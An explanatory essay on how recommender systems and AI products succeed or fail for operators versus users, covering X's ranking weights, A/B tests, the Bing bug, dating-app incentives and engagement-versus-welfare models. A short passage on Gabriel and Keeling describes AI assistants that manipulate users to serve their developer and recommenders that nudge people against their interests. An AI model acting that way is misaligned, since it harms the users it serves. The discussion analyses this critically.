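# Success and failure of AI systems when users and companies value different things

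## Recommenders, the people they affect and the measures in use

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, songs, social media posts, products or job advertisements, for a particular person. There are usually too many items for anyone to look through. The operator is the company or institution that runs the recommender and chooses what it should maximize, and the user is the person who receives the recommendations. The two often want the same thing, since a music service that bores its listeners will lose them. But the operator earns money from subscriptions, advertisements and hours of listening, while the listener may care about finding music she loves or getting to sleep on time. A change to the software can therefore succeed by the operator's standards but fail by the user's. The same problem arises with chatbots, a newer technology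 that answers users directly instead of ranking other people's items.

### How a ranking comes about

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. According to the notes to that code (X, 2026), the software first gathers posts it might show, called candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a network-wide search for posts similar to those the user has reacted to. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code as of August 2026, reports that of a few thousand candidates, 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the screen.

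The scoring has two parts. A machine-learning model estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the operator gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

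The example below uses two posts and three actions. The weights come from X's August 2026 code, as listed in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: weight × probability | Post B: probability | Post B: weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
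| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Score | | | 0.12 | | 0.21 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Weights can also be negative. In the August code a report had a weight of −234, so if the model predicted a 1-in-2,000 chance that this user would report post B, the post's score would fall by 0.117 and it would drop below post A. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and that rare actions need large weights because their tiny probabilities would otherwise add almost nothing to the sum. Hutchinson's description of the weights as points per action wrongly suggests that a post gains five points whenever somebody replies.

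Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can turn out right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. If the operator in the example raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 3, post A would score 0.37 and post B 0.31, and their order would flip even though the model's predictions stayed the same. Li and Gao note that X lowered the weight of a reply from 13.5 in its 2023 code to 5 in August 2026. Mick, a user who follows each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of a "not interested" tap had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

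*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists "rescoring factors" that then multiply the weighted sum, for instance to push down posts from accounts the user does not follow or to stop one author from filling the feed. The software also mixes in advertisements. Other platforms work similarly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the typical core of a ranking algorithm as the same kind of weighted sum, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

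### Who has a stake in the ranking

A recommender's ranking affects more people than the user who sees it. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people affected into types, with an imaginary music streaming service as the example.

In music streaming, the listener is the user and the streaming company is the operator. Providers supply the items, so they are the musical artists and their labels. Upstream parties are connected to the service through the providers but don't supply items themselves. A songwriter, for example, collects royalties when the service plays someone else's recording of the song. Downstream parties are affected by what users choose, like the owner of a concert hall where a recommended artist might perform. Third parties, usually regulators, have no direct dealings with the recommender but have an interest in how it runs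 or are affected by it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to tell users the main criteria behind a ranking.

| Party | In the music service | Goals | Measures that would track them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development | Ratings, reviews, musical knowledge, sharing |
| Provider | Artist or label | Income, a larger audience | Revenue, exposure, trends in listening |
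| Upstream party | Songwriter | Income, recognition | Royalties, inclusion in playlists |
| Downstream party | Concert venue | Income, a well-planned schedule | Ticket and merchandise sales, concertgoers' feedback |
| Operator | Streaming company | Income, customer loyalty | Revenue, retention of customers |
| Third party | Regulator | Protection of listeners and artists | Fairness and representation, such as exposure by type of artist |

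Some of these goals conflict. The company might earn more by favouring artists who are already popular, which would leave lesser-known ones with few new listeners. Operators seldom discuss such conflicts in public. Burke and colleagues found one admission at the bottom of a Spotify help page, where the company says that it puts listener satisfaction first, but that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence some recommendations.

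The right-hand column of the table holds proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome somebody cares about. Burke and colleagues work one through for an artist who wants to build an audience. Count how often each user plays the artist's songs in a month, and let the audience $A_r$ of artist $r$ be everyone above some threshold. Then count the people outside that audience who received a recommendation for one of the artist's songs and played it to the end. If there are $n$ of them, the metric is

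$$m_r = \frac{n}{|A_r|}$$

An artist with 2,000 regular listeners and 300 such newcomers scores 0.15. A star with five million regulars and 50,000 newcomers scores only 0.01, but has little reason to worry because most people who might like the music already know it. A low score is a concern mainly for emerging artists. Even a high score does not prove that the audience is growing, since a person can finish one song and never come back. A real audience takes years to build and shows up in habits and ticket sales, much of which the service cannot track.

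Outsiders can rarely calculate even this much. The datasets that researchers normally use contain almost nothing about anyone except the users.

### What an operator can measure

Cunningham and colleagues divide the metrics that platforms use into six classes. Most disputes about whether a recommender works are about which of these classes to trust.

Engagement is any action a user takes on an item: a click, a like, a comment, a share, or the time spent watching or listening. Operators can record enormous quantities of it at almost no cost. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement.

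Retention measures how much people actively choose to come back to the platform as a whole, and operators usually count it in daily active users, monthly active users or sessions. A listener who skips half the songs but opens the app every morning has low engagement with many items but high retention.

An item's quality score doesn't depend on who is looking at it. Platforms score items for traits such as informativeness, toxicity, nudity and spam. The scores come from paid raters, classifiers trained on human labels, or fixed rules. Google's search raters follow published guidelines, and whoever writes such guidelines decides what counts as quality.

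An item-level survey asks the user about one item. Facebook and Instagram, for example, have asked "Is this post worth your time?" Platforms usually show such questions to a random sample, which is an advantage over likes and comments, since a small share of users often produces most of those. But answers are scarce, so several platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered and use the predictions in ranking much as they use predicted clicks. The predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The wording of the scale also matters, because people rarely give anything below four out of five. YouTube responded at one point with a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

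A user-level survey asks about a person's whole experience or general attitudes. YouTube has asked people whether their home page that day held too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has surveyed users about their experiences in the previous seven days, including bullying and harassment. Such questions can pick up harm that an automatic classifier misses, because whether a message counts as harassment may depend on who sent it and what happened before. Overall satisfaction is harder to work with, because most single changes to a ranking move it too little to detect reliably.

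User controls are settings that change what a person will see later: follow, block, mute, "see less like this", or a switch to a chronological feed. When people use them, they give a good signal of what those people want. Negative controls especially often agree with quality scores and survey answers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on predicted negative feedback in Twitter's published formula because it let users improve their feeds by flagging what they did not want. But on most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any control other than "follow", and the default strongly affects which settings people have. An internal Meta document from 2021 found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

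### A/B tests and holdouts

Operators run experiments called A/B tests to find out what a change to the recommender does. They randomly assign users to two versions of the product and compare how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, the groups should not differ in any other way that matters, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change.

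Platforms as large as TikTok have so many users that they can detect, and act on, effects of a hundredth of a percent. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent test at TikTok of a new method for finding videos to consider recommending in one area of the app's content. Over two successive launches, the method raised engagement with that area by about 4.15%. Engagement across the app rose by about 0.01%, all of it from the second launch. The area may be a small part of TikTok, or users may mostly have shifted their attention from other videos, and the two percentages are not enough to tell which.

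Operators typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some effects take longer to appear, so operators also keep holdouts, which are groups of users who stay on an older or altered version, typically for six to twelve months and sometimes for years. Facebook once gave a random group a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula and weaker defences against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active, so Facebook would have wrongly concluded from the one-month results that the quality terms reduced activity in the long run.

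Both methods miss some effects because of how operators build them. They normally report an average, so a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest. And when the operator randomizes users, the test measures only effects on users. In the music service, both groups of listeners draw on the same artists, so an artist's income reflects both versions and the comparison cannot show how a full launch would change it. Cunningham and colleagues point out this limit in the platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who post or on the viewers' friends.

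### Accuracy, the older yardstick

Academic researchers mostly had no platform to experiment on, and instead judged recommenders by how accurately the software predicts what users will rate highly or click. Suppose a listener has played 100 songs. The researcher hides 20 of them, gives the recommender the other 80, and checks how many of the hidden songs appear near the top of its list. Recall is the share of hidden songs that the list recovers. Other scores, such as normalized discounted cumulative gain, give more weight to hidden songs placed higher up.

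*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommender as a function that takes a user, an item and the record of past interactions and returns a score. Traditionally, that score is a prediction of the user's own preference, so an item the user rates higher should also score higher. The paper traces this approach to the first recommenders, which suggested newsgroup posts, films or restaurants and took no part in any sale. Because no price or seller was involved, it was natural to predict the user's taste.

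A recommender can be very accurate and still do little good. The easiest songs to predict are the ones the listener was going to play anyway, so a recommender can score well by listing them without helping her discover anything. Predicting a click correctly also does not show what the listener did or experienced afterwards. Recommending an artist to an existing fan does not bring the artist a new audience. The operator may not profit either. Burke and colleagues cite research in which business measures and accuracy measures diverge, and other work in which greater accuracy comes with less diversity, novelty or fairness.

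## Success and failure relative to a person, a goal and a period

Suppose a music service adds autoplay, so that a new song starts whenever the last one ends. The company finds that people listen longer and concludes that the feature works. A listener who plays music to fall asleep finds that autoplay keeps her awake and concludes that it doesn't work. Both can be right, because "it works" leaves out who the feature works for and what goal it serves.

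A complete verdict has six parts. The table fills them in for the listener and for the company.

| Part | The listener's verdict | The company's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| System | The app with autoplay | The app with autoplay |
| Goal, and whose it is | The listener's: enough sleep | The company's: income from listening |
| Measure | Nights asleep by eleven | Hours played per user |
| Threshold | No fewer nights than before | At least 1% more hours |
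| Period | One month | One month |
| Alternative | The app without autoplay | The app without autoplay |

Let $M_T(S)$ be the value of the measure over period $T$ with system $S$, and $M_T(A)$ its value with the alternative $A$, where higher numbers are better for the goal. The system succeeds if

$$M_T(S) - M_T(A) \geq \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold. Otherwise it fails.

In an invented example, the listener is asleep by eleven on 15 nights with autoplay and would have been on 22 without it. The difference is −7, below her threshold of 0, so the feature fails for her. It succeeds for the company because hours played rise by 6%. If the alternative is instead no music at all, and she would have been asleep by eleven on only 12 nights without music, the app with autoplay gives her three more nights and counts as a success for her.

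A person can live through a given month only once, so $M_T(A)$ is always an estimate. An A/B test can estimate it well for the average user, but not for a particular listener. The threshold for success is also a choice. A 0.01% rise in engagement, like the one TikTok measured, is a success only for a company that aimed for that much or less.

A system can be judged against a goal that its operator did not have in mind. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) holds that a recommender's design should ultimately maximize its owner's utility, which includes users' satisfaction to the extent that the owner values it. This fairly describes how companies build recommenders, but it does not determine how anyone else should judge them. Burke and colleagues later pointed out that an evaluator can check a system against any party's interests, whether or not its designers considered those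 interests.

Companies that run many experiments routinely specify most of the parts of a success claim. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft tested six versions of a "Find a home" box on its property site. Microsoft received a referral fee when visitors clicked through to partner sites. The team judged the versions by average revenue per user, and the winner raised it by almost 10%. That was a clear success for Microsoft, but revenue per user doesn't show whether more visitors found a home.

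### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Two of the executives' main long-term goals for Bing were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by the obvious measures.

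People who did not find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on advertisements more often, because the advertisements looked more relevant beside the bad results.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries down into its factors. A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. For any month,

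$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

Suppose that a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, which makes 20 queries. If a bug forces her to make 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22, a gain of 10%. If she then gets fed up and comes back only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17.6, although each session still contains more queries than before. (These numbers are invented.)

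A change in queries per session is hard to interpret because the number may rise when people work harder for the same answer and fall when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues would reduce it only if users still completed their tasks. They assumed that satisfied users come back more often, which makes sessions per user easier to interpret, so they made it a key part of Bing's criterion for experiments. Bing also wanted to raise the total number of users, but could not use that number in the same way because the design of an experiment fixes how many people see each version. Revenue could count in a change's favour only if sessions per user did not fall.

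Sessions were the better criterion for Microsoft, but they were a substitute for tasks per user, which Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count if they had had a good way to identify tasks. People's return may also not prove that a system serves them well. Kohavi and colleagues inferred the bug's long-run damage rather than measuring it. They compare it to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to competitors.

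### Why verdicts conflict

The Bing experiment involved three kinds of disagreement. The first was between goals, since users wanted answers and Microsoft wanted revenue. The second was between two measures of one goal, Bing's growth, because queries per user and sessions per user need not rise together. The third was between periods, because revenue could rise during the experiment while revenue from the same customers over many years fell.

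An evaluator can identify the source of a disagreement by making the other parts of the two verdicts the same. If the company judges a change by this week's revenue and its critics judge it by users' satisfaction after a year, she can first compare revenue and satisfaction over the same year. Any conflict that remains does not come from the period. The remedy depends on the source. Evidence can show which of two measures follows the goal more closely. A longer experiment can show what happens later, although someone must still decide how much early losses matter. But if two people want different things, even perfect data can't resolve their conflict, though it can describe it more precisely.

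Dating services often rank candidates to maximize the total number of matches, meaning pairs of people who like each other's profiles, but more matches may not keep more users. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, simulated a service with 1,000 people on each side and compared several ways of ranking candidates. The ranking that maximized matches produced by far the most and random ranking produced the fewest, yet almost the same share of users stayed with both. The extra matches had gone mostly to popular people who already had plenty, while people with few matches left. A third method, which steered matches towards people whose decision to stay depended on them, kept more users with only about 70% as many matches as the match-maximizing ranking. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) gives the same reason for testing a retention-based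 ranking on Wantedly Visit, a real job-matching site.

Whether Match Group's plan for its dating app Tinder counts as a success depends on the period over which it is judged. Match Group, which also owns Hinge, has a chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, who told investors in February 2026 that Tinder's revenue would keep falling that year. According to AllMind AI's *Match Group Q4 2025 Match Group Inc Earnings Call*, he said the company was changing the product to improve results for users and long-term growth, "but with short-term revenue trade-offs". Someone who judges the plan by revenue in 2026 will call it a failure, and Rascoff could agree and still keep the plan. The company's results can also be mixed within a single quarter. According to the headline of *Match Group unter Druck* (2026), its third-quarter revenue fell while its profit margins rose.

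### Malfunction, harm and disappointment

People often use "failure" for three other things. A system malfunctions when it does not run as its makers designed it to. It harms someone when it leaves that person worse off in a way that matters. It disappoints someone when it falls short of what that person expected. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Failure without malfunction, harm or disappointment is common in product testing. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. A redesigned button that runs properly and hurts nobody has still failed if it leaves its target measure unchanged, but a team that knows how few ideas succeed will hardly be disappointed.

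In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector, one of the cases in Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. Owners could silence it by waving a hand, and the company found in testing that the sensor could also switch off when nobody intended it. Suppose this happens in a kitchen during a year without a fire or a gas leak. The detector has malfunctioned, but its owner is unhurt and suspects nothing. It has not failed if the measure is how many real dangers it failed to report that year, though it would have failed by a stricter measure, such as the number of hours it was ready to sound.

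A system can cause harm even when it does what its operator wants. Some foreign students in Britain had cheated on an English test by sending other people to take it for them. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for such cases and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, began to cancel visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Suppose the lowest estimate was right, the software ran as designed, and officials got the list of suspects they wanted. Innocent students on the list, who had expected nothing from the system, would still have lost their visas.

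Disappointment depends on what someone promised. Raji and colleagues say that IBM's Watson may have been fully capable of certain useful tasks in medicine, but that IBM sold it as a cure for all of health care's problems. A hospital that bought it for one of those tasks, and found that it worked, could still feel let down because of the advertising. The best-known customer, the cancer centre MD Anderson, cancelled its contract after spending $62 million without getting results, which was a failure as well as a disappointment.

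### A dating service whose best match costs it two subscribers

Dating services are a hard case for any definition of success, because users may leave once they have found a partner. CaseySoftware's *Working for a Dating Website*, an account by a developer who worked for one, explains that the site loses two customers when a member finds a partner, but only one when a member finds nobody and leaves.

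Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) gives monthly revenue per paying user of $20.72 for the last quarter of 2025. As a rough estimate, if two people meet and cancel subscriptions that each would have kept for six more months, the company loses about $249 in revenue. It recovers that amount if their story persuades two friends to subscribe for six months each.

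The same match can therefore be both a success and a failure without contradiction. It succeeds for the couple, whose goal is a lasting relationship. A suitable measure for them is whether they are still together after a year, compared with whoever they would have met without the app. The match fails for the company if the measure is subscription income over six months and the alternative is a pleasant but unsuitable match. Over five years it might succeed for the company too, depending on how many new customers a happy couple brings in, which the company could investigate.

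Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, worked out how far the two goals can pull apart. In their model, the quality of a match, $u$, runs from 0 for a worthless match to 1 for a perfect one. The chance that a user later returns to look for someone new is $q(u)$. They assume that nobody returns after a worthless match, having lost faith in the site, or after a perfect one, having no need of it. One curve with this shape is

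$$q(u) = u(1-u)$$

which peaks at $u = 0.5$. A site that wanted as many returning users as possible would like to give everyone a half-good match. A site that put its users first would maximize the sum of all the $u$ values. With this curve, Abeliuk and colleagues prove that users of the selfish site get at least 18% of the match quality they could have had, however many people join. That is a guarantee about the worst case, and it does not rule out a very large loss.

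The result changes when Abeliuk and colleagues add competition between sites. They assume that a user who wants to date again is more likely to return to the same site if her last match there was good. If she doesn't return, she goes to a rival. The less often people come back from rivals, the more a selfish site gains from good matches. If a user who has left for a rival has a 1% chance of returning at each step of the model, the site's ideal match quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.9.

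They also ran an experiment with slot machines in place of partners. Each participant received a machine with an unknown average payout and played up to ten rounds. In each round, the player could keep the machine, ask for another, or stop and take 6 cents for every round left. A "fair" algorithm assigned machines to maximize the players' total winnings, and a "selfish" one assigned them to maximize requests for a new machine. The selfish algorithm got at least 50% more requests, while the fair one paid players up to twice as much. Players under the selfish algorithm were not significantly more likely to quit, so an operator who watched only the number of people leaving would have missed the players' lower winnings. The algorithms had the average payouts from the start, but no dating site knows in advance how well two people will get on.

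The usual measure of retention also does not distinguish good exits from bad ones. Kishimoto and colleagues call retention the ultimate goal for most platforms. In their data from a large Japanese dating service, a user who logged in during February 2025 but not in March counted as lost, whether they had fallen in love or given up.

Match Group has looked for a measure closer to what its users want. It says it aims to help people "connect and then step away" into the real world, and it tracks "Sparks", the number of users who have what it calls six-way conversations. *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* (Match Group, 2026) describes Sparks as a proxy for real connection. Sparks is a better proxy than logins because a conversation at least involves two people who want to talk. But the conversations take place in the app, so counting them does not show who met or how their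 meetings went.

### Four combinations of user and operator success

Taking users and the operator together, there are four possible results. The table gives a case of each.

| | Operator succeeds | Operator fails |
|---|---|---|
| **User succeeds** | Tinder's face verification cuts contact with bad actors at little cost in revenue | A couple meets through a dating app and both partners cancel |
| **User fails** | Bing's bug worsens search results and raises revenue | A dating recommender spreads attention evenly, few people match and more users leave |

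Match Group reports that face verification cut interactions with bad actors by more than half in the markets where Tinder introduced it, with minimal impact on revenue. This counts as success for the company only if its threshold is avoiding a serious loss of income, which is reasonable for a safety feature. Both sides may also gain in other ways. *Competing by Restricting Choice* shows, with a simplified model of online dating, that a service can compete successfully while offering its customers fewer candidates and charging them more.

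In a second simulation by Kishimoto and colleagues, based on records from the Japanese service, some rankings failed both sides. Most pairs of people in those records had no chance of matching, and rankings that were random or distributed exposure by a fairness rule wasted many recommendations on such pairs. These rankings produced few matches and kept markedly fewer users than the ranking that maximized matches. In the first simulation, where matches were easier to get, random ranking kept almost as many users as maximizing matches did. So a judgment of success or failure may hold only for one kind of market, even if both sides agree on it.

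A case can also move from one cell to another when the period changes. If Kohavi and colleagues are right about the long run, Microsoft would eventually have failed along with its users had it kept the Bing bug. The case of the couple who cancelled may move into the cell where everyone succeeds if enough of their friends sign up.

### Can a product simply not work?

A serious objection to this approach is that some products fail by any sensible standard, and asking "for whom?" may give their sellers an excuse. Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate the ethics of AI too often assume that the systems work. They say that weighing a product's harms against its benefits makes sense only if it works, and that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. They cite a trial of facial recognition by New York's public transport authority, which went ahead despite a reported error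 rate of 100%.

Raji and colleagues studied 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the causes into four groups. Some systems are built for impossible tasks, such as software meant to detect criminality from a face. Others are badly engineered, like the benefits formula that Idaho built after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors. Some fail after release, when conditions change or people use them in unexpected ways. In the last group, the seller misstates what the product can do. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but the argument does not depend on how common such products are.

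A defender of the six-part definition can accept most of this. Once the six parts are specified, whether the system met the threshold is a question of fact, even though the verdict depends on a goal. An error rate of 100% is a failure for every party that wanted to recognize faces. The verdict "It does not do what its seller promised" also depends on a goal, which is the buyer's purpose, and its threshold is the seller's claim.

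Raji and colleagues encounter the same dependence on person and goal when they try to define a working product. They consider three definitions. The product could be fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It could do what the seller claims, but a seller can promise too little to solve the buyer's problem. It could meet the expectations of everyone affected, but this is too broad because it brings in every ethical concern at once. They settle for a list of ways that products fail, and acknowledge that the parties' expectations differ and can be disputed. The difficulty is greater for products with no single purpose. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces their list, notes that it is hard to say definitively whether general-purpose AI functions, partly because some problems appear only in real use.

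Asking whose goal is at stake also helps explain why useless products survive. Raji and colleagues describe an automated welfare system in Indiana, part of a $1.4 billion contract, that increased application denials by 54%. The system failed people who were entitled to help, but an official who wanted to spend less on welfare could have counted the same denials as a success.

Still, the objection shows how someone could abuse the definition. The seller of a useless product can nearly always find some party and some measure by which it succeeded, even if that measure is only sales. An evaluator can prevent this by testing whether the product's advertised function serves the buyer's purpose before considering any other verdict.

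### When a system unduly favours its developer

We can use the six-part definition to show that a system succeeded for its operator and failed its users, but not whether the operator did anything wrong. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling address that question in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They write mainly about AI assistants, which carry out tasks for a user, but also mention recommenders that nudge people towards behaviour that does them no good. They consider the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and call an assistant misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one of these at another's expense in any of six ways. One is to favour the developer over the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals.

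The list deliberately leaves out assistants that favour the user over the developer. Gabriel and Keeling give the example of strong privacy protections that users value but that deprive the developer of valuable data. If the product then loses money, they say, it may be aligned with human values but not commercially viable. The dating couple's happy departure would be a similar case, in which the company may have a business problem but nobody has done anything wrong.

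They add two cases in which a system harms the user or society and benefits nobody, for example because it breaks. They call such a system misaligned *simpliciter*, meaning without qualification. Their account otherwise compares the interests of different parties, but these cases allow it to cover the products that worry Raji and colleagues.

The word "disproportionately" matters because a developer can profit from its users without the system being misaligned. In the slot machine experiment, the selfish algorithm raised requests for a new machine by at least half and cut players' winnings by up to half. Most people would call that a bad deal for the players, but calling it disproportionate requires a rule that the experiment does not provide. Gabriel and Keeling would draw this rule from principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation, and they do not specify those principles.

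*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) examines when it is appropriate for a developer to use its control over how a user engages with an assistant. Its framework applies when a person uses the assistant over a long time, comes to rely on it, and depends on a developer that can change it at its own discretion. A companion or adviser that someone consults every day might meet these conditions, but a single bad search result would not.

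## Does continued use show that a system serves its users?

An operator accused of profiting at its users' expense can reply that nobody has to use the product, and that people keep using it. This argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People choose what they use.
2. They choose what they value.
3. So if people use a system more, they get more value from it.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. If continued use shows that a system serves its users, the operator can tell from its logs whether user welfare is rising, without asking users. User welfare means how well a person's life goes with the system compared with a named alternative.

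### The best case for trusting behaviour

The first premise is too broad. If a listener picks one song and her music service plays the next eight automatically, it is a stretch to say that she chose the ninth. A defender of the argument can concede such cases and limit the premise to products that people open on purpose and could easily drop. A listener who gets nothing from a music service can cancel it in a minute and try a competitor's. If she has paid for it for three years, an outsider who thinks it does her no good should have to explain why.

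The defender can also point out that surveys are poor evidence. People who spend an hour in an app give up other uses of that hour, while survey respondents can choose whatever answer sounds respectable without giving anything up. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first, and only 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Yet *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 5,000 active American users of X in 2023, and about three-quarters of them had the algorithmic feed switched on. Neither figure settles much. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so some of those users may never have chosen it, and the heaviest social media users in the poll preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

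People may also be bad at describing a feed they would like. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what each participant wanted to see. Participants preferred the tailored feed 40% of the time and a baseline feed 38% of the time. Those who had done the interview tended to love or hate their tailored feed.

The defender has a fair point about surveys, but bad surveys don't make behaviour a good measure, and the second premise also has problems.

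### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that one guest has nearly emptied. He wants her to be happy, but he can't tell from her eating whether she loves chips or hopes he will take the bowl away, because she will keep eating in either case if he leaves it there.

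The operator in the model is like this host. It wants only to make users better off and earns nothing extra from keeping them longer, but it sees only their behaviour. Any harm it does comes from misreading that behaviour. A greedy operator might do worse, but greed isn't needed to explain why people regret the time they spend.

The user sees items one after another and has two selves. The reflective self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 2, thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self, system 1, only reacts to the item on the screen. Four quantities describe what happens:

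- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- $q$, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, who then goes straight on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving.

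A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. After that she would like to stop, but she can't until an item fails to hook her. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which are worth nothing to her and cost her $W$ each. The expected session length $T$ and the expected value $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

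If $S$ would be negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose a video app has $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$ (all numbers here are invented). The operator tries two changes, autoplay, which makes it harder to stop, and a better selection of videos, which keeps the reflective self interested for longer.

| Version | $p$ | $q$ | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length $T$ | Value $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
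| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| With autoplay | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| With better selection | 0.5 | 0.857 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

In an A/B test, autoplay and a better selection each lengthen the average session by a third. Autoplay halves the value users get and the better selection raises it by half, but the operator cannot tell from session length which change helped users.

Suppose the operator keeps making the app more moreish. When $p$ reaches five-sixths, the average session is 10 items long and worth nothing to the user. If $p$ rises any higher, she deletes the app. The operator would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the longest sessions always gives the user zero value.

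Moreishness can help the user, though, because gripping content may also be better. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$, while $q$ stays at 0.8. The user's value is then 5 at $p = 0$ and peaks at 6 when $p = 0.5$. Up to that point, an operator that raises $p$ to lengthen sessions also helps her. Beyond it, her value falls while sessions keep growing until $p$ is about 0.9, where she watches more than 13 items and again gains nothing.

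Kleinberg and colleagues also describe how use can rise while value falls even when users don't act on impulse. Content can take longer to give people what they want, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Suppose $p = 0$ and the user wants five videos worth 2 each, for a net value of 5. If the operator replaces them with padded videos worth 1.4 each, and she now needs ten, her session doubles in length and her net value falls to 4. She made every choice deliberately and took the best option available. Both premises of the argument hold, but its conclusion is false because the operator changed the options. Bing's users were in much the same position during the bug, when they had to search again for answers they should have found the first time.

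### What the freedom to leave guarantees

In this model, the freedom to leave protects the user. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app and takes into account how long she will get stuck there, so $S$ never falls below zero. If she keeps coming back, she is at least as well off as she would be doing something else.

Continued use sets only a low floor on a system's value to a user, since a user with a value of 0.1 returns just as a user with a value of 6 does. The floor also depends on her predicting her own sessions correctly, which people who lose track of time evidently don't. And it depends on the alternative. If all her friends arrange their evenings in one app, $W$ is small for anyone outside it, so she will use the app even if it is poor. Experiments in which people stop using a platform compare it with the alternative more directly than usage data can.

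Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an operator that maximizes engagement comes close to maximizing user welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such a service to a salad bar. An operator can't confirm from session lengths alone that its service meets these conditions.

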